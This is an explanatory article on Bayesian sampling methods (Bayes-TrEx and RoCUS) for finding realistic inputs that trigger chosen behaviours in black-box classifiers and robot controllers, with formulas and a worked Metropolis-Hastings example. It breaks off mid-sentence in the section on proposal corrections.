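# Bayesian sampling for finding the range of behaviours of black-box models and controllers

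## What is the problem, and what does one need to know first?

Bayesian sampling of model behaviour is a way to test machine-learning models and robots. The tester names a behaviour, such as a confident mistake or a jerky movement, and a program samples realistic inputs that lead the model to behave that way. The program only has to run the model and read its output. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method around 2020, first for image classifiers, which sort images into classes, and then for robot controllers, which choose a robot's movements.

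*Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (Zhou, 2023) gives an example of what such a search can find. A classifier for CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, assigned a 97.1% probability of containing a sphere to a scene that contained only cubes and cylinders. The scene looks ordinary, so a person choosing test cases by hand would have had no reason to pick it.

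Developers usually look for a model's mistakes with a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use afterwards to count how often the model is right. This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. Suppose a kind of confident mistake occurs once in 100,000 realistic inputs. A test set of 10,000 then has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of it, while a system that handles a million inputs a day will make the mistake about ten times daily. Zhou points out that even when a few instances turn up, they may not be typical of how the model goes wrong. Conditions also tend to change between development and use, and a fixed test set can't be adapted to the new conditions.

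A model can also get a high average score for bad reasons. Zhou imagines a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, where the centre's machine prints a small timestamp in the corner. Most of the cancer cases carry the stamp, so the model can score very well by detecting it. The model would then miss cancers in images from any hospital that doesn't print one. A developer who already suspects the timestamp can check it in an afternoon, but checking is harder when something may be wrong and nobody knows what.

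Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) observe in *RoCUS* that robot benchmarks mostly measure whether the robot finished the job, averaged over many runs. A robot arm that always reaches its target gets a perfect score on such a benchmark, even if it regularly passes very close to an obstacle on the way.

### Why not simply search for a bad input?

Finding an input that produces a given output is often easy. With an image classifier, one can start from any image and change its pixels little by little until the classifier gives the desired output. Research on adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a model, has shown since 2013 that tiny changes to a correctly classified image can produce a confident wrong answer, and that images resembling pure noise can also get confident answers. Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, object that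 nothing in this procedure keeps the result among the kinds of images the model was meant for. The search can end at a picture no camera would have taken, so the developer learns little about normal use.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car. A tester might discover that the car swerves wildly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour. That finding is close to useless if the car will only drive in New York City, where cars seldom go that fast and practically never meet livestock. It would be more useful to know that the car swerves, though somewhat less wildly, at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards it.

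Unlikely inputs matter when someone is trying to cause harm, because an attacker can use any input that works. But a developer who wants to know what the system will do in ordinary use needs plausible inputs that show the behaviour.

One can find qualifying inputs by generating plausible ones at random and running the model on each, but this is slow when few qualify. Zhou reports that each step of a search through CLEVR scenes took 3.75 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, if one scene in 100,000 qualified, collecting a hundred of them would take more than a year. Bayesian sampling concentrates the runs on inputs that are more likely to qualify.

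### Models, controllers and behaviour functions

A black-box model is one that a tester can run on chosen inputs without using its internals. People also use the term for models that are too complicated to understand, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Only the first meaning matters for sampling, so a model whose code is fully public still counts as a black box if the sampling method doesn't use the code.

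A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability it gives a class is called its confidence in that class. Confidence can be high even when the answer is wrong.

A robot's controller is the program or network that chooses the robot's actions. A task is one situation the controller has to handle, such as a target position for the arm and a layout of obstacles. A rollout is one run of the controller on one task, and the resulting path is called a trajectory. Some controllers use random numbers, so they can produce different trajectories on the same task.

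To search for a behaviour one has to turn it into a number. A behaviour function is the rule that does this. Zhou's thesis gives several for classifiers:

- For an even split between two classes, take the difference between their probabilities and look for inputs where it is close to zero.
- For a confident mistake, take the probability of the predicted class if the prediction is wrong, and zero if it is right. Then look for values close to one.

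For a robot, the number is calculated from its trajectory. It could be the average distance to the nearest obstacle, how far the path strays from a straight line, or the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which measures how abruptly the robot moves. The tester may want a particular value, such as a commute time of one hour, or as large a value as possible.

The choice of function matters because a search can find only what the function measures. Average distance to obstacles, for example, won't single out a path that stays well clear of them for most of its length but has one near miss.

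### What is Bayesian about it

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a person starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believe before seeing the evidence. The likelihood measures how well each possibility fits the evidence. Combining the two gives the posterior, the updated belief.

Behaviour sampling uses Bayes' rule but gives its terms different meanings. The prior is the distribution of inputs or tasks that the tester regards as realistic. The likelihood is how closely the model's behaviour on an input matches the requested behaviour. The program draws samples from the posterior, which is the prior reweighted towards inputs that match. Zhou and colleagues admit that they use the three terms "quite liberally", because data aren't revising anyone's beliefs in the usual sense.

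Suppose, using invented numbers, that the New York car meets a pedestrian stepping out on one drive in a thousand, and the swerve that follows scores 0.3 as a match for "swerves badly". A farm animal appears at high speed on one drive in ten million, and that swerve scores a perfect 1. Multiplying frequency by match gives the pedestrian 3,000 times the weight of the animal. The animal can still be sampled, but a tester who looks at a few hundred samples will probably see only pedestrians.

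The results therefore depend heavily on the prior, which someone has to supply. For rendered scenes, it can be the procedure that generates them. Nobody has such a procedure for photographs or handwriting, so the MIT group trained a second neural network to produce realistic images. A poor prior makes the audit unreliable, because the program will treat strange inputs as normal or never reach ordinary ones. The tester can also deliberately choose a prior that differs from the training data, to see how a robot would behave in a place it wasn't built for.

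Behaviour sampling is Bayesian in a different sense from a Bayesian neural network. It puts a probability distribution over inputs and leaves the trained network unchanged. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than a single value for each. The spread of that distribution expresses how uncertain the network's predictions are. Booth and colleagues note that their method needs only a prediction confidence, so it can also examine a Bayesian network. Behaviour sampling can't repair a badly calibrated model, so if a network is overconfident, a search for evenly split predictions may return very few examples, or none.

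### A chain that moves through inputs

To generate inputs according to their weights, the method uses a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current position.

Booth and colleagues illustrate this with a toy experiment that uses simple pictures of a triangle on top of a rectangle. A short triangle on a wide rectangle looks like a house, and a tall triangle on a slim rectangle looks like a rocket. The pictures vary only in the rectangle's width and height and the triangle's height. Booth and colleagues trained a classifier on 16,000 of these pictures, and it reached 97.3% accuracy. They then searched for pictures that the classifier would rate as equally likely to be a house or a rocket.

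The chain starts with three numbers drawn from the prior. The program changes them slightly at random, renders the new picture, and runs the classifier on it. It then compares the new picture's score with the old one's, where the score combines how plausible a picture is with how close the classifier's output is to an even split. The chain always moves to a better picture and sometimes moves to a worse one, with a probability that shrinks the worse the new picture is. Accepting some worse pictures keeps the chain from getting stuck at the first good one. Over a long run, the time the chain spends in any region is proportional to that region's share of the posterior.

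The pictures the method found had an average confidence of 51.0%, and it found many more ambiguous ones than random drawing from the prior did. Some had proportions halfway between a house and a rocket. Others had extreme shapes that one might not have guessed, such as a very low rectangle. A problem with only three numbers is an easy test, and a chain that covers such a small space easily may take far longer to cover a large one.

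### Where gradients are missing

For a neural network, following the gradient is often a better way to search than random nudging. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the output changes as the input changes, so a program can use it to work out which way to shift every pixel to raise the confidence. Gradients exist only where a computation is differentiable, meaning roughly that it responds smoothly to small changes. Neural networks are generally differentiable, and training them depends on it.

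But the network is usually only one part of what has to run. In the CLEVR search, the program edits a description of the scene, which lists the objects, their colours and their positions, rather than the pixels. A renderer turns the description into an image, and the classifier turns the image into probabilities. The classifier has a gradient with respect to the pixels, but the renderer that the MIT group used provides no gradient, so the program can't follow the classifier's gradient back to the scene description. Some entries in the description couldn't have a gradient under any renderer, because an object is either red or blue, with no small step between them.

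In a robot simulator, the trajectory can stop varying smoothly with the environment when the robot touches something. In the navigation experiments of Zhou and colleagues, a simulated robot that runs into an obstacle slides along its surface. If the obstacle is shifted slightly, the robot may miss it, and the rest of the trajectory can look quite different. One of the controllers was a neural network, which is differentiable on its own, but it ran inside a loop of sensor readings and possible collisions that was not. With a physical robot, there is no computation to differentiate.

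The difficulty may come from the controller itself. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a common type of motion planner, first tries to go straight to the target. If something is in the way, it draws a random point, finds the nearest point it has already reached, and tries to connect the two, repeating this until a path exists. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so a tiny change in the task can turn a success into a failure and send the robot round the other side of the room.

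Sometimes the gradient exists but the tester can't access it. For example, a company that offers a model through an online interface returns the output but does not share the weights.

"Black-box" describes the least access the approach needs, so a tester can still use gradients when they are available. For handwritten digits, one neural network generated the images and another classified them, so the whole pipeline was differentiable and the MIT group used a gradient-based sampler.

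### Where the approach came from

The work began in late 2019 as a course project by Serena Booth and Ankit Shah, who invited Yilun Zhou, also from Julie Shah's lab, to join. Their first paper, with the houses and rockets, dates from January 2020. It took some inspiration from Scenic, a 2018 programming language for describing random scenes, whose designers had used it to look for clear classification failures. Booth and colleagues wanted to find examples that produce any chosen level of confidence, including cases where the classifier does well.

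Bayes-TrEx, the full method for classifiers, followed in February 2020 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling) came out in December 2020 and extended the idea from single inputs to tasks and trajectories. The roboticist Nadia Figueroa joined Zhou, Booth and Julie Shah for that paper.

Zhou's thesis groups both under the name "transparency by example". The idea is that people understand a model by understanding its various behaviours, and understand a behaviour by studying representative cases of it. Most work on explaining models starts with whatever test images are available and tries to explain the model's outputs on them. Zhou proposes that the tester choose a behaviour first, then use it to decide which inputs are worth explaining.

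## How does a question about behaviour become a probability distribution?

To use a sampler, a tester has to express the chosen behaviour as a weight for every possible input. The weight should be high when the input is realistic and the model shows the behaviour. The MIT group first worked out such weights for classifiers and then adapted them to robots.

### The exact target

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, start with a classifier $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a list of probabilities, one for each class. The tester writes down a second list, $\mathbf{p}$, with the probabilities that the classifier should output. If the classifier tells corgis from loaves of bread, the list (0.5, 0.5) asks for pictures on which it is evenly split. Bayes' rule then gives

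$$p(x \mid f(x)=\mathbf{p}) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(f(x)=\mathbf{p} \mid x).$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, $p(x)$ is the prior, and the last factor is the likelihood. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to".

The classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so the likelihood is zero for any input whose output differs from the target $\mathbf{p}$, however small the difference. The exact posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the level set, the set of all inputs for which the classifier outputs exactly $\mathbf{p}$.

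A level set usually has no volume. In the experiment with houses and rockets, three numbers describe each picture, so each picture is a point in three-dimensional space, and the pictures that get exactly 50% form a surface. A surface has zero volume ("measure zero"), so a point drawn at random has no chance of landing exactly on it. Some models, such as decision trees, are exceptions. A decision tree can output only a limited number of values, so whole regions of inputs share the same output, but those regions may still be very small.

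A Markov chain can't find the surface either. Random-walk Metropolis, the kind of chain described earlier, compares the weight of the current input with the weight of a slightly changed one. Away from the surface both weights are zero, so the comparison gives no direction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients to make longer moves, but the gradient of the weight is also zero there. The all-or-nothing likelihood causes this even if the classifier has a useful gradient.

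### Widening the level set

Booth and colleagues solve this by giving partial credit for near misses. They imagine reading the classifier's output through a noisy instrument. The reading $u$ has one entry per class, and each entry follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true output:

$$u_i \mid x \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(f(x)_i,\ \sigma^2).$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the tolerance. The program now samples inputs as if the instrument had shown exactly the requested list, $u=\mathbf{p}$:

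$$p(x \mid u=\mathbf{p}) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i (f(x)_i-\mathbf{p}_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The relaxed posterior gives a positive weight to every input with some probability under the prior, and the weight rises as the output approaches the target. The chain can start anywhere and move towards inputs that qualify.

Booth and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.05 in all their experiments. When the request concerns a single probability, an input that misses the target by 0.05 gets 61% of the weight of a perfect match. One that misses by 0.1 gets 14%, and one that misses by 0.2 gets about 0.03%. Inputs that miss by 0.2 therefore have to be about 3,000 times as common as perfect matches to be sampled equally often.

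As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the relaxed posterior approaches the exact one:

$$\lim_{\sigma\to 0} p(x \mid u=\mathbf{p}) = p(x \mid f(x)=\mathbf{p}).$$

As $\sigma$ grows, the credit becomes nearly the same for every input, and the samples look like draws from the prior. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the samples more informative about the behaviour but harder to obtain. The program can also start with a large $\sigma$ and shrink it gradually during the run.

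The widened level set is thicker where the classifier's output changes slowly from one input to the next, because many neighbouring inputs fall within the tolerance. Very few do where the output jumps from "house" to "rocket" over a tiny change in shape. Evenly split examples will therefore come mostly from gradual transitions, even when $\sigma$ is tiny. A tester who drew inputs from the prior and kept the near matches would see the same imbalance.

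The normal distribution is one of several possible choices. In the earlier work with houses and rockets, Booth and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to one. It allowed fairly large departures from the target. When they asked for pictures that the classifier would call a house with 99.9% confidence, the samples averaged 94.9%, and the lowest was 84.1%. With normal noise, the entries of $u$ need not add up to one, but this causes no problems because the program always fixes $u$ at the requested list.

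### Asking for less than the whole list

The general formula compares every class with its target, which is unwieldy for a classifier with hundreds of classes, but most requests need only one or two numbers.

To find inputs on which the classifier is confident in class $i$, the program looks only at that class and aims for 1:

$$u \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(f(x)_i,\ \sigma^2), \qquad u^*=1.$$

Here $u^*$ is the value at which the program fixes $u$. The probabilities of the other classes need not be specified separately, since they must be zero if class $i$ has probability one.

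An even split between classes $i$ and $j$ takes two numbers:

$$u_1 \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(|f(x)_i-f(x)_j|,\ \sigma_1^2), \qquad u_1^*=0,$$

$$u_2 \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\min(f(x)_i,f(x)_j)-\max_{k\neq i,j} f(x)_k,\ \sigma_2^2\big), \qquad u_2^*=0.5.$$

The difference $u_1$ isn't enough by itself. If the tester wants handwritten digits that could be a 1 or a 7, a clear 3 would also pass, because both classes get almost no probability and the difference between them is close to zero. $u_2$ is based on the lower probability of the two chosen classes minus the highest probability among the other classes. This number reaches 0.5 only if the 1 and the 7 share all the probability equally. For the clear 3 it is about −1, so the 3 gets practically no weight.

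Zhou adds a formula for inputs on which the classifier is undecided among all classes. It is the highest class probability minus the lowest, with a target value of zero.

A tester can find confident mistakes with the same formula by changing the prior. Booth and colleagues remove every cube from the distribution of CLEVR scenes, then sample scenes in which the classifier predicts one cube with high confidence. Every such prediction must be wrong, so nobody has to label the samples. But because the samples contain no cubes, they can't show how the classifier miscounts cubes in scenes that do contain some.

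### Searching a generator's inputs

An MNIST picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and most settings of those pixels look like static. A chain that changed the pixels directly would also need a formula for $p(x)$, the probability of each picture, which nobody has for handwriting.

The generator, the neural network that the MIT group trained to produce realistic images, avoids both problems. It takes a short list of random numbers $z$, called the latent variables, and turns it into a picture $x=g(z)$. For the digits, $z$ has only five entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The chain moves through these five numbers instead of the pixels:

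$$p(z \mid u=u^*) \;\propto\; p(z)\; p(u=u^* \mid z).$$

The prior $p(z)$ has a standard formula, so the program never has to calculate the picture's probability. After the chain finishes, the program turns the sampled values of $z$ into pictures for the tester.

The same scheme applies to the CLEVR scenes, where $z$ is the scene description and $g$ is the renderer. For the digits, "realistic" now means "something this generator often produces". If the generator never produces a 7 with a crossbar, the audit can't include one, however often people write them.

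### From inputs to tasks and trajectories

With a robot, there is an extra step between the situation and the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues write $\pi(t)$ for the prior over tasks $t$, and $p(\tau \mid t)$ for the distribution of trajectories $\tau$ that the controller produces on a task. A behaviour function $b(\tau,t)$ turns each trajectory into a number, and the tester asks for the value $b^*$. The exact posterior covers tasks and trajectories together:

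$$p(t,\tau \mid b=b^*) \;\propto\; p(b=b^* \mid t,\tau)\; p(\tau \mid t)\; \pi(t).$$

If neither the controller nor the simulated world involves chance, each task has exactly one trajectory, and the program only has to sample tasks.

When a controller uses random numbers, a strange trajectory can come from a strange task or from an unlucky run on an ordinary one. The joint distribution includes both cases. To sample from it, Zhou and colleagues treat the controller's random numbers as part of the situation. The task and the random numbers together determine the trajectory, and the program can change either of them and run the controller again.

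They handle randomness in a simulated world in the same way, but the randomness in a physical robot's runs can't be replayed. One of their suggestions is to repeat each task several times and use the average behaviour. This changes the question, because a robot that jerks violently on one run in twenty may have an unremarkable average.

### Three behaviour functions

Many of the behaviour functions in RoCUS have the same form. One takes a quantity $V(x)$ that has a value at each point $x$ of the path, adds it up along the path and divides by the path's length $\lVert\tau\rVert$:

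$$b=\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau V(x)\,ds.$$

This is a line integral, and $ds$ stands for a tiny piece of the path. Dividing by the length gives an average, so a long path doesn't score higher just for being long. The points $x$ can be positions in space or, for a robot arm, sets of joint angles.

For **straight-line deviation**, $V$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point, $\mathrm{proj}(x)$, on the straight line through the start and the end:

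$$b=\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \lVert x-\mathrm{proj}(x)\rVert\,ds.$$

Suppose a robot has to reach a point ten metres away and travels in two straight legs, passing through a point five metres to the side of the midpoint. Its distance from the direct line rises steadily from zero to five metres and then falls back to zero, so its average deviation is 2.5 metres.

For **obstacle clearance**, $V$ is the distance to the nearest point $x_o$ of the obstacles $\mathcal{O}$:

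$$b=\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \min_{x_o\in\mathcal{O}}\lVert x-x_o\rVert\,ds.$$

A near miss barely lowers this average. A robot that stays a metre from everything for 9.9 metres and then passes within a centimetre of a wall for the last ten centimetres still has an average clearance of 99 centimetres. Zhou and colleagues also define a near-obstacle velocity, an average speed that weights each part of the path by one divided by its distance to the nearest obstacle. In that average, the last ten centimetres would get about half the weight.

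For **average jerk**, $V$ is the size of the third derivative of position with respect to time:

$$b=\frac{1}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\int_\tau \lVert \dddot{x}\rVert\,ds.$$

This is an average over distance, so a jolt while the robot is barely moving has little effect on it. A tester who cares about such jolts would do better to average over time. RoCUS accepts any function that returns a number for a trajectory, so testers can write their own.

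### Setting the tolerance by volume

RoCUS has two modes. Matching mode looks for a particular value, such as a commute of one hour or a deviation of zero. It has the same difficulty as the classifier problem, since few or no tasks give exactly that value, and Zhou and colleagues relax it with the same bell curve:

$$\hat b \mid b \sim \mathcal{N}(b,\sigma^2), \qquad t,\tau \sim p(t,\tau \mid \hat b=b^*).$$

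The tolerance is harder to choose for a controller than for a classifier. A classifier's probabilities always run from 0 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.05 means much the same thing for every model. For jerk, a tolerance of 0.05 could be far too strict or so loose that every task passes, depending on the robot and the units.

Zhou and colleagues therefore ask the tester for a share of the prior, $\alpha$, which they call the volume, and calculate $\sigma$ from it. They choose $\sigma$ so that

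$$\int_{b^*-\sqrt3\,\sigma}^{b^*+\sqrt3\,\sigma} p(b)\,db=\alpha,$$

where $p(b)$ is the distribution of behaviour values over ordinary tasks drawn from the prior. The band around the target must contain a share $\alpha$ of ordinary runs.

The factor $\sqrt3$ comes from matching the standard deviation of the bell curve to that of a cut-off. A cut-off that accepts everything within a distance $w$ of the target corresponds to a uniform distribution with standard deviation $w/\sqrt3$, which equals $\sigma$ when $w=\sqrt3\,\sigma$. With this cut-off, one could sample the posterior by drawing tasks from the prior, running the controller and keeping only the runs inside the band, which would be a share $\alpha$ of the total. With the bell curve, $\alpha$ is only approximately the share of the prior that the samples represent.

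To estimate $\sigma$, the tester first runs the controller on a batch of ordinary tasks. Suppose the batch has 1,000 tasks and $\alpha$ is 1%. The tester sorts the runs by their distance from the target and looks at the tenth closest. If it is 0.26 metres away, then $\sqrt3\,\sigma=0.26$ and $\sigma$ is about 0.15 metres. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and a much smaller $\alpha$ would need a much larger batch.

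The choice of units no longer affects the weights. If the tester measures in centimetres, the tenth closest run is 26 away and $\sigma$ becomes 15. The weight depends only on the distance from the target divided by $\sigma$, so every task keeps its weight. The same is true for any change of scale, but not for every change to the behaviour function. Squaring the deviation, for instance, leaves the same runs inside the band around zero but spreads the weight among them differently.

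The rule fails if too many runs hit the target exactly. If a planner drives perfectly straight on 5% of tasks, no tolerance can shrink the band around zero deviation to 1% of tasks. The tester can instead draw tasks at random and keep the straight runs. The same method works for yes-or-no behaviours such as collisions, as long as they aren't too rare.

### A worked example

The effect of $\sigma$ is easiest to see in a case simple enough to solve by hand. Let an input be a single number $x$ with the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ as its prior, so values near 0 are common and values beyond 3 are rare. Let the behaviour be the number itself, $b(x)=x$. The tester asks for 3 with a tolerance of 0.5. The weight of each $x$ is then

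$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-3)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{5}{2}(x-2.4)^2\right).$$

Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives the right-hand side, which is another bell curve, with mean 2.4 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45.

The tester asked for 3, but the samples are centred on 2.4 and only about 9% of them reach 3 or more, because the method compromises between likely and striking inputs. Under the prior, values near 2.4 are about five times as common as values near 3. Being 0.6 away from the target cuts their weight by only about half, so they end up about 2.5 times as common among the samples.

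The band from 3 − 0.87 to 3 + 0.87 contains 1.6% of the prior, so $\alpha$ is about 1.6%. Drawing numbers at random and keeping those in the band would also work, but it would take about 61 draws for each number kept. The kept numbers would average 2.49, close to the 2.4 from the bell curve.

For any tolerance, the posterior mean in this example is $3/(1+\sigma^2)$ and the variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. The table gives the results for several values.

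| Tolerance σ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Volume α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.45 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 0.10 | 0.16% |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.015% |

With a tolerance of 2, the samples barely differ from ordinary inputs. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 makes them all show the requested behaviour, but they then occupy a very small part of the prior, and a chain has to take tiny steps to stay inside it.

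Tiny steps become a serious problem in more than one dimension. *Manifold lifting* (2020), which studies samplers when the noise is very small, describes a posterior concentrated in a thin layer around a surface. Its density changes sharply across the surface and slowly along it. A step short enough to stay in the layer moves the chain very little along the surface, so reaching a distant part takes a great many steps. For houses and rockets, a very small tolerance would give pictures at almost exactly 50%, but a chain that started with squat rectangles might take a very long time to reach the tall ones.

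If an audit's samples fall short of the target, the model may be incapable of the behaviour on realistic inputs. It may also be capable of the behaviour, but somewhat milder cases are so much more common that they dominate the samples. Repeating the search with a smaller tolerance $\sigma$ helps to distinguish these explanations. In the table, the mean rises to 3 as $\sigma$ shrinks. If the model couldn't go beyond 2.5, the mean would stop rising there.

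### When there is no target value

Sometimes the tester wants as much of a behaviour as possible, for example the worst swerving. One could set the target to infinity, but then every trajectory would be infinitely far from it. Maximal mode, the other mode of RoCUS, first squeezes the behaviour into a range with a top end:

$$b_0=\frac{b-\mathbb{E}[b]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[b]}}, \qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b_0}}, \qquad \hat\beta\sim\mathcal{N}(\beta,\sigma^2), \qquad t,\tau\sim p(t,\tau\mid\hat\beta=1).$$

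The program standardises the behaviour by subtracting the average over ordinary tasks and dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the units. It then applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An average run gets 0.5, a run two standard deviations above average gets 0.88, and one five above gets 0.993. The target is 1, which a run can approach but not reach.

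The volume rule is the same as before, except that the band lies entirely below the target, from $1-\sqrt3\,\sigma$ to 1. To find the smallest values of a behaviour, the tester negates it. For a behaviour that can't go below zero, such as straight-line deviation, the tester can instead use matching mode with a target of zero.

Because the sigmoid flattens out at the top, making an already extreme run more extreme adds little to its credit. Suppose the behaviour is normally distributed over ordinary tasks and $\alpha$ is 5%, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.093. An average run gets less than a millionth of full credit, while a run three standard deviations above average gets 88% and one five above gets 99.7%. A task that leads to the three-deviation run has to be only about 13% more common than one that leads to the five-deviation run to appear as often. The prior therefore largely determines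 which clearly bad swerves the tester sees, and in New York more of them will involve pedestrians than farm animals.

### Is this really Bayesian?

This approach is arguably Bayesian only in form. *Chapter 7 MCMC under the Hood*, from the statistics textbook Bayes Rules, uses a model very similar to the worked example, with a standard normal prior and normal noise, but its prior describes an unknown average, and its observation is a measurement that varies around that average. In behaviour sampling, $x$ is an input that the program is free to choose, and the 3 is a requested value rather than a measurement with an error of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they use the Bayesian terms loosely.

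The objection is right about the noise, but it goes too far if it dismisses the rest. An engineer might find in a log that a robot moved with a certain jerk, with no record of what the robot was doing. The task is then a real unknown, and $p(t,\tau\mid b=b^*)$ is the ordinary Bayesian answer to what it probably was. The distribution has a meaning even without the engineer. If the prior matches how often tasks occur in use, the exact posterior gives the frequency of each task among the runs that show the behaviour, which is a fact about the robot and its surroundings.

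The relaxed posterior needs a different defence, which comes from work on approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). Statisticians use ABC for models that they can simulate but whose likelihood they can't calculate. They simulate data with different parameter values and keep the values whose simulated data are close to the real data. *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (2008) proves that a version of this procedure, which accepts each value with a probability that depends on the size of the mismatch, samples exactly from the posterior that would hold if the data equalled the model's output plus random error. The paper describes this as exact inference "but for the wrong model". Similarly, the engineer's relaxed posterior would be exact if the log had recorded the jerk with a normal error of size $\sigma$.

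Modelling real measurement error faithfully isn't always the best use of computing time. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) tests this on a toy problem with a known error distribution. For the same number of simulations, a sampler aimed at the correct posterior produced the equivalent of about 2,700 independent draws, while an ABC sampler with a convenient error term produced more than 11,000, though from a slightly different distribution. Behaviour sampling has no true error to model, so it is reasonable to choose the bell curve for convenience.

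As a result, no data can show that a tolerance is correct. Two testers who choose different values of $\alpha$ will get different collections of examples from the same robot, and neither collection is wrong. A reader can't judge how typical the examples are without knowing which $\alpha$ was used.

Maximal mode is the least Bayesian part of the method. In matching mode, shrinking $\sigma$ brings the samples closer to an exact posterior that does not depend on the tester's choices. Maximal mode has no such posterior, because no run ever reaches $\beta=1$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the samples concentrate around the most extreme behaviour available, however improbable the task, and the method becomes the worst-case search it was meant to improve on. The weights in maximal mode are better understood as a scoring rule, related to methods that weight situations by the exponential of a cost. The sampler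 still works, because a Markov chain needs only a weight for each input, whatever the weight means.

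## How does the sampler work without gradients, and what does it lose?

The relaxed posterior gives every input a weight. Zhou and colleagues use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to turn these weights into a collection of examples. The algorithm requires only the model's output. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the original version in 1953 to simulate molecules, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. Booth and colleagues used the algorithm's simplest form, random-walk Metropolis, for the CLEVR scenes.

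### The algorithm

1. Start from a random input, run the model on it and calculate its weight.
2. Propose a new input by changing the current one slightly at random.
3. Run the model on the new input and calculate its weight (the prior probability times the match with the requested behaviour).
4. Divide the new weight by the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new input. If it is below 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
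5. Add the current input to the list of samples. After a rejection, this means listing the old input again.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then discard the first part of the list.

The program uses only ratios of weights, so it never has to calculate the total weight of all inputs, which would require running the model on every possible scene.

The program has to list the current input again after a rejection, or inputs would appear in the wrong proportions. Suppose there are two inputs, A with a weight of 3 and B with a weight of 1, and the program always proposes the other one. It accepts every move from B to A and a third of the moves from A to B. A visit to A therefore lasts three steps on average and a visit to B lasts one, so the list contains three As for every B. Without the repeats, the list would read A, B, A, B, and the two inputs would appear equally often.

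We can apply the rule to the previous section's worked example, which has a standard normal prior, a target of 3 and a tolerance of 0.5. The weight $w(x)$ of an input is its prior factor times its match factor.

| Input x | Prior factor | Match factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.607 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 1.4 | 0.375 | 0.0060 | 0.0022 |
| 2.4 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.0273 |
| 2.8 | 0.020 | 0.923 | 0.0183 |

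Suppose the chain is at 1.0 and the program proposes 1.4. The new input is less common, but it matches the target about 18 times as well, so the ratio is

$$\frac{w(1.4)}{w(1.0)}=e^{2.4}\approx 11,$$

and the chain always moves. Later the chain is at 2.4 and the program proposes 2.8. The ratio is now

$$\frac{w(2.8)}{w(2.4)}=e^{-0.4}\approx 0.67.$$

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it gets 0.35, the chain moves to 2.8. If it gets 0.81, the chain stays at 2.4, and the program adds 2.4 to the list again. The program can reject this move even though 2.8 is closer to the requested value, because 2.8 is only about a third as common as 2.4 under the prior.

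Suppose the chain had started at −2. The weight there is about $10^{-21}$ of the weight at 2.4, so a correct collection of samples would practically never include −2. But the chain has to move through the values in between, and the list includes every value it visits. Discarding the first part of the list, called the burn-in, is meant to remove these early samples. Some programs also thin the list, for example by keeping only every tenth sample, because neighbouring samples are very similar.

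If the proposed changes are tiny, the program accepts nearly all of them but the chain hardly moves, and if they are huge, most lead to inputs with very low weights. Poppelaars and van Daalen (2026), in *Choosing the right MCMC sampler*, recommend first scaling every variable to run from 0 to 1. A typical change of 0.05 to 0.2 then works for most problems, though it still needs tuning.

### Changing scenes and obstacles

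Booth and colleagues shift each position in a CLEVR scene description by a normally distributed amount. They choose each colour at random, with probabilities that favour the current one, so a red cube usually stays red but occasionally turns blue.

In the navigation experiments of Zhou and colleagues, fifteen points determine where the obstacles are, so a task consists of thirty coordinates, each between −0.7 and 0.7. The sampler changes all thirty at once, drawing each change from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, truncated to keep every coordinate within this range.

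The cut-off makes the program more likely to propose some moves than their reverse. From a coordinate of exactly 0.7, half of the bell curve is out of bounds, so the program doubles the other half. From 0.6, only 16% is out of bounds, so the program scales up the rest by less. As a result, it is about 1.7 times as likely to propose a move from 0.7 to 0.6 as the reverse. Without a correction, this would push obstacles away from the edges for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

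Hastings's generalisation corrects for this. Let $q(t\to t')$ be the probability density of proposing task $t'$ from task $t$. The ratio becomes

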